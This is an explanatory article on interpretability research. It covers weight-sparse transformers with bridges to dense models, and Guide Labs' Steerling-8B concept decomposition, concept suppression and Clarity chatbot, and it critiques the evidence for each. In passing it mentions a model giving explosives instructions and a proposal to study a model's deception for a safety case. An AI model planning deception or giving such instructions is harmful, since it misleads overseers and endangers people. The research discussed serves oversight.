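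For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training also improved the predictions but tended to make the circuits larger, so a model that is readable at one checkpoint may be less readable at a later one.

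In a comment on leogao's 2025 Alignment Forum post about the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper has no answer yet, and it acknowledges that complex behaviour would produce extremely large circuits and might have no simple description.

Two closely related follow-ups, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) and *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, examine whether a single weight has an explanation that holds across all the training text and not just in one task. Their automated method could explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, and far fewer weights in dense ones. The share of nonzero weights explained is more informative than the share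 of all weights, because a weight of zero does nothing and needs no explanation. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, a method could score 99.9% across all weights without explaining any of the network's behaviour.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

Developers will keep using dense models, so Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations from one model to the other at each layer. The training objective is for the early layers of one model, connected by a bridge to the later layers of the other, to produce nearly the same output as the dense model alone.

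A researcher can then find a readable channel in the sparse model, change it and translate the change into the dense model. In one test, the researchers gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type so that it indicated a single mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark.

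In the other test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's output moved in the expected direction, but less strongly. Both tests used hand-picked channels in four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. A bridge also translates imperfectly between the two models, so a clear explanation of the sparse model might still be wrong about the dense one.

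### Giving a model 33,732 concepts

Gao and colleagues had to work out what each node meant after training. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model trained with concepts that already had names. It has about eight billion weights and is a diffusion language model, meaning it learns to fill in hidden tokens and can produce several at once.

Guide Labs first needed a list of concepts and examples of each:

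1. A language model wrote descriptive tags for 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents.
2. Software grouped 14 million different tags into 33,732 concepts, and a language model named each group. The names range from broad themes to narrow topics, and some describe tone.
3. A smaller model labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion passages, with these concepts.

To check the names, the company showed people lists of words that occur unusually often in passages with a given label. Eight people rated possible names for 34 concepts from 1 to 5. The company's names scored 3.98 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but different concepts. So the names fit the labelled text well, at least in this small sample. The study did not test whether Steerling uses a concept in the way its name suggests.

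Just before the model chooses its tokens, a concept module splits its final activations, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

- k is the part the module attributes to named concepts. Each has its own direction, which the module multiplies by the concept's strength.
- u comes from a larger set of unnamed concepts, which the model learns from whatever the named ones leave out. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the company reports finding some for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages.
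- ε is the remainder.

The last step is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the remainder. Suppose "risk" scores 10, with 1 from named concepts, 7 from unnamed ones and 2 from the remainder. A developer can list the contributions and see which named concepts favoured the word.

### How much the names explain

This sum would work even if the concepts were meaningless, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Guide Labs acknowledges that a large remainder would make the breakdown "practically vacuous", so it randomly leaves the remainder out during training to make the model rely on it less.

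The company measures success by the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs, and reports that this share rises as models get larger and train for longer. But the measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a high share doesn't mean that a person can read the reasons for a prediction. In the example, the share would be 80%, although named concepts supply only 10% of the score.

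The module also comes after all the other layers, so it can show that a concept for danger contributed to the word "risk", but not how the earlier layers activated that concept. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that Guide Labs trains the model to match the labels, which might make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. This objection is too strong for the last step, where the named concepts are part of the sum that determines the output. There is more reason to doubt that the labels fully describe the concepts. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender, so suppressing it would change more than the name suggests. To discourage such hidden meanings, the company sometimes replaces the model's own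 estimates with the correct labels during training.

### Switching a concept off

Developers can suppress a concept without changing the weights. The software pushes the activations in earlier layers away from the concept's direction, then lowers the scores of the tokens that the concept favours:

new score = old score − s × max(0, a)

Here a is the amount by which the concept's direction raises a token's score, and s sets the strength of the suppression. Guide Labs' example is a concept for publishing, which raises the score of "ISBN" but lowers that of "problem". If, for illustration, a is 2 for "ISBN" and −1 for "problem", and s is 3, the formula above lowers the score of "ISBN" by 6 and leaves that of "problem" unchanged. Subtracting s × a would also lower "ISBN" by 6, but it would raise "problem" by 3, so the model might start writing "problem" for no reason.

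A developer can calculate this part of the effect beforehand, though the push in earlier layers is harder to predict. Suppressing a word may also affect its legitimate uses, since it lowers the score of "ISBN" even when a user needs a book's number.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using these tools for debugging. In its example, the model gives instructions for making explosives, and the developers identify and suppress the concepts behind the answer. This is quicker than retraining but, like all steering, temporary.

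In June 2026 Guide Labs opened an invitation-only preview of Clarity, a chatbot built on a version of Steerling that can follow instructions. Users can click on part of an answer to see its concepts, then amplify or suppress a concept and compare the results (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*).

In one demonstration, Clarity describes a computer scientist in terms that assume the person is a man. After the user suppresses a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description becomes gender-neutral. Plant and Guo conclude that people can be more confident about using the chatbot in hiring. One description is weak evidence, because it does not test how the chatbot would judge applicants. The concept's name also doesn't refer to gender, so a user would have had trouble predicting the result or knowing what else might change.

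Clarity also displays training passages that resemble an answer. Guide Labs' launch post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that the model can trace any token to its training data. But the technical report describes a search for similar passages and says that the result doesn't show what caused an answer.

### Steerling's test scores

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens. It reports that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ from Steerling in their data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept module.

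For that purpose, the company trained much smaller models with and without the module. It found a small, fixed difference in how performance improved with more computation, and concluded that interpretability does not reduce performance more as models grow. That conclusion is plausible because the module takes up about 89% of the weights in a ten-million-weight model but only 4% in Steerling.

However, such a large module handicaps the smallest models, so they have more to gain from growing. According to the report, this probably exaggerates how fast models with the module improve as they grow. Guide Labs did not train an eight-billion-weight model without the module for comparison.

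All these figures come from Guide Labs. The forum post contains an argument but no test. Outsiders can download Steerling and test it, but the release does not include the training code, which makes it harder to repeat the comparison with and without the module.

### Who would pay for a readable model?

A company that wants the most capable model has little reason to spend 100 times as much on a sparse one. Gao and colleagues accept this and propose using sparse models for study. They would like to build a series of sparse models, the most capable of which would match GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, and look for patterns that also appear in dense models.

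The bracket circuit gives this idea some support, because dense models failed on the same long lists. But two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, so researchers would still have to check whether the dense model uses the same mechanism. Gao and colleagues also suggest training a sparse model with bridges on a narrow subject, such as deception, and using the results in a safety case. That would take less work than explaining everything a model does, but a model may use knowledge from outside the chosen subject to plan a deception.

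Steerling loses much less performance but explains much less of the network. An employer or lender that must justify its decisions might accept somewhat worse performance in return for a record of the concepts behind each answer. The record would help to spot an obviously improper reason, but it could not rule one out.

If an employer suppresses every named concept related to gender, the mention of a women's college in an application could still affect the result through an unnamed concept or the remainder. To check, an auditor would submit pairs of applications that differ only in such details and compare the decisions. This test works equally well on models that aren't readable.
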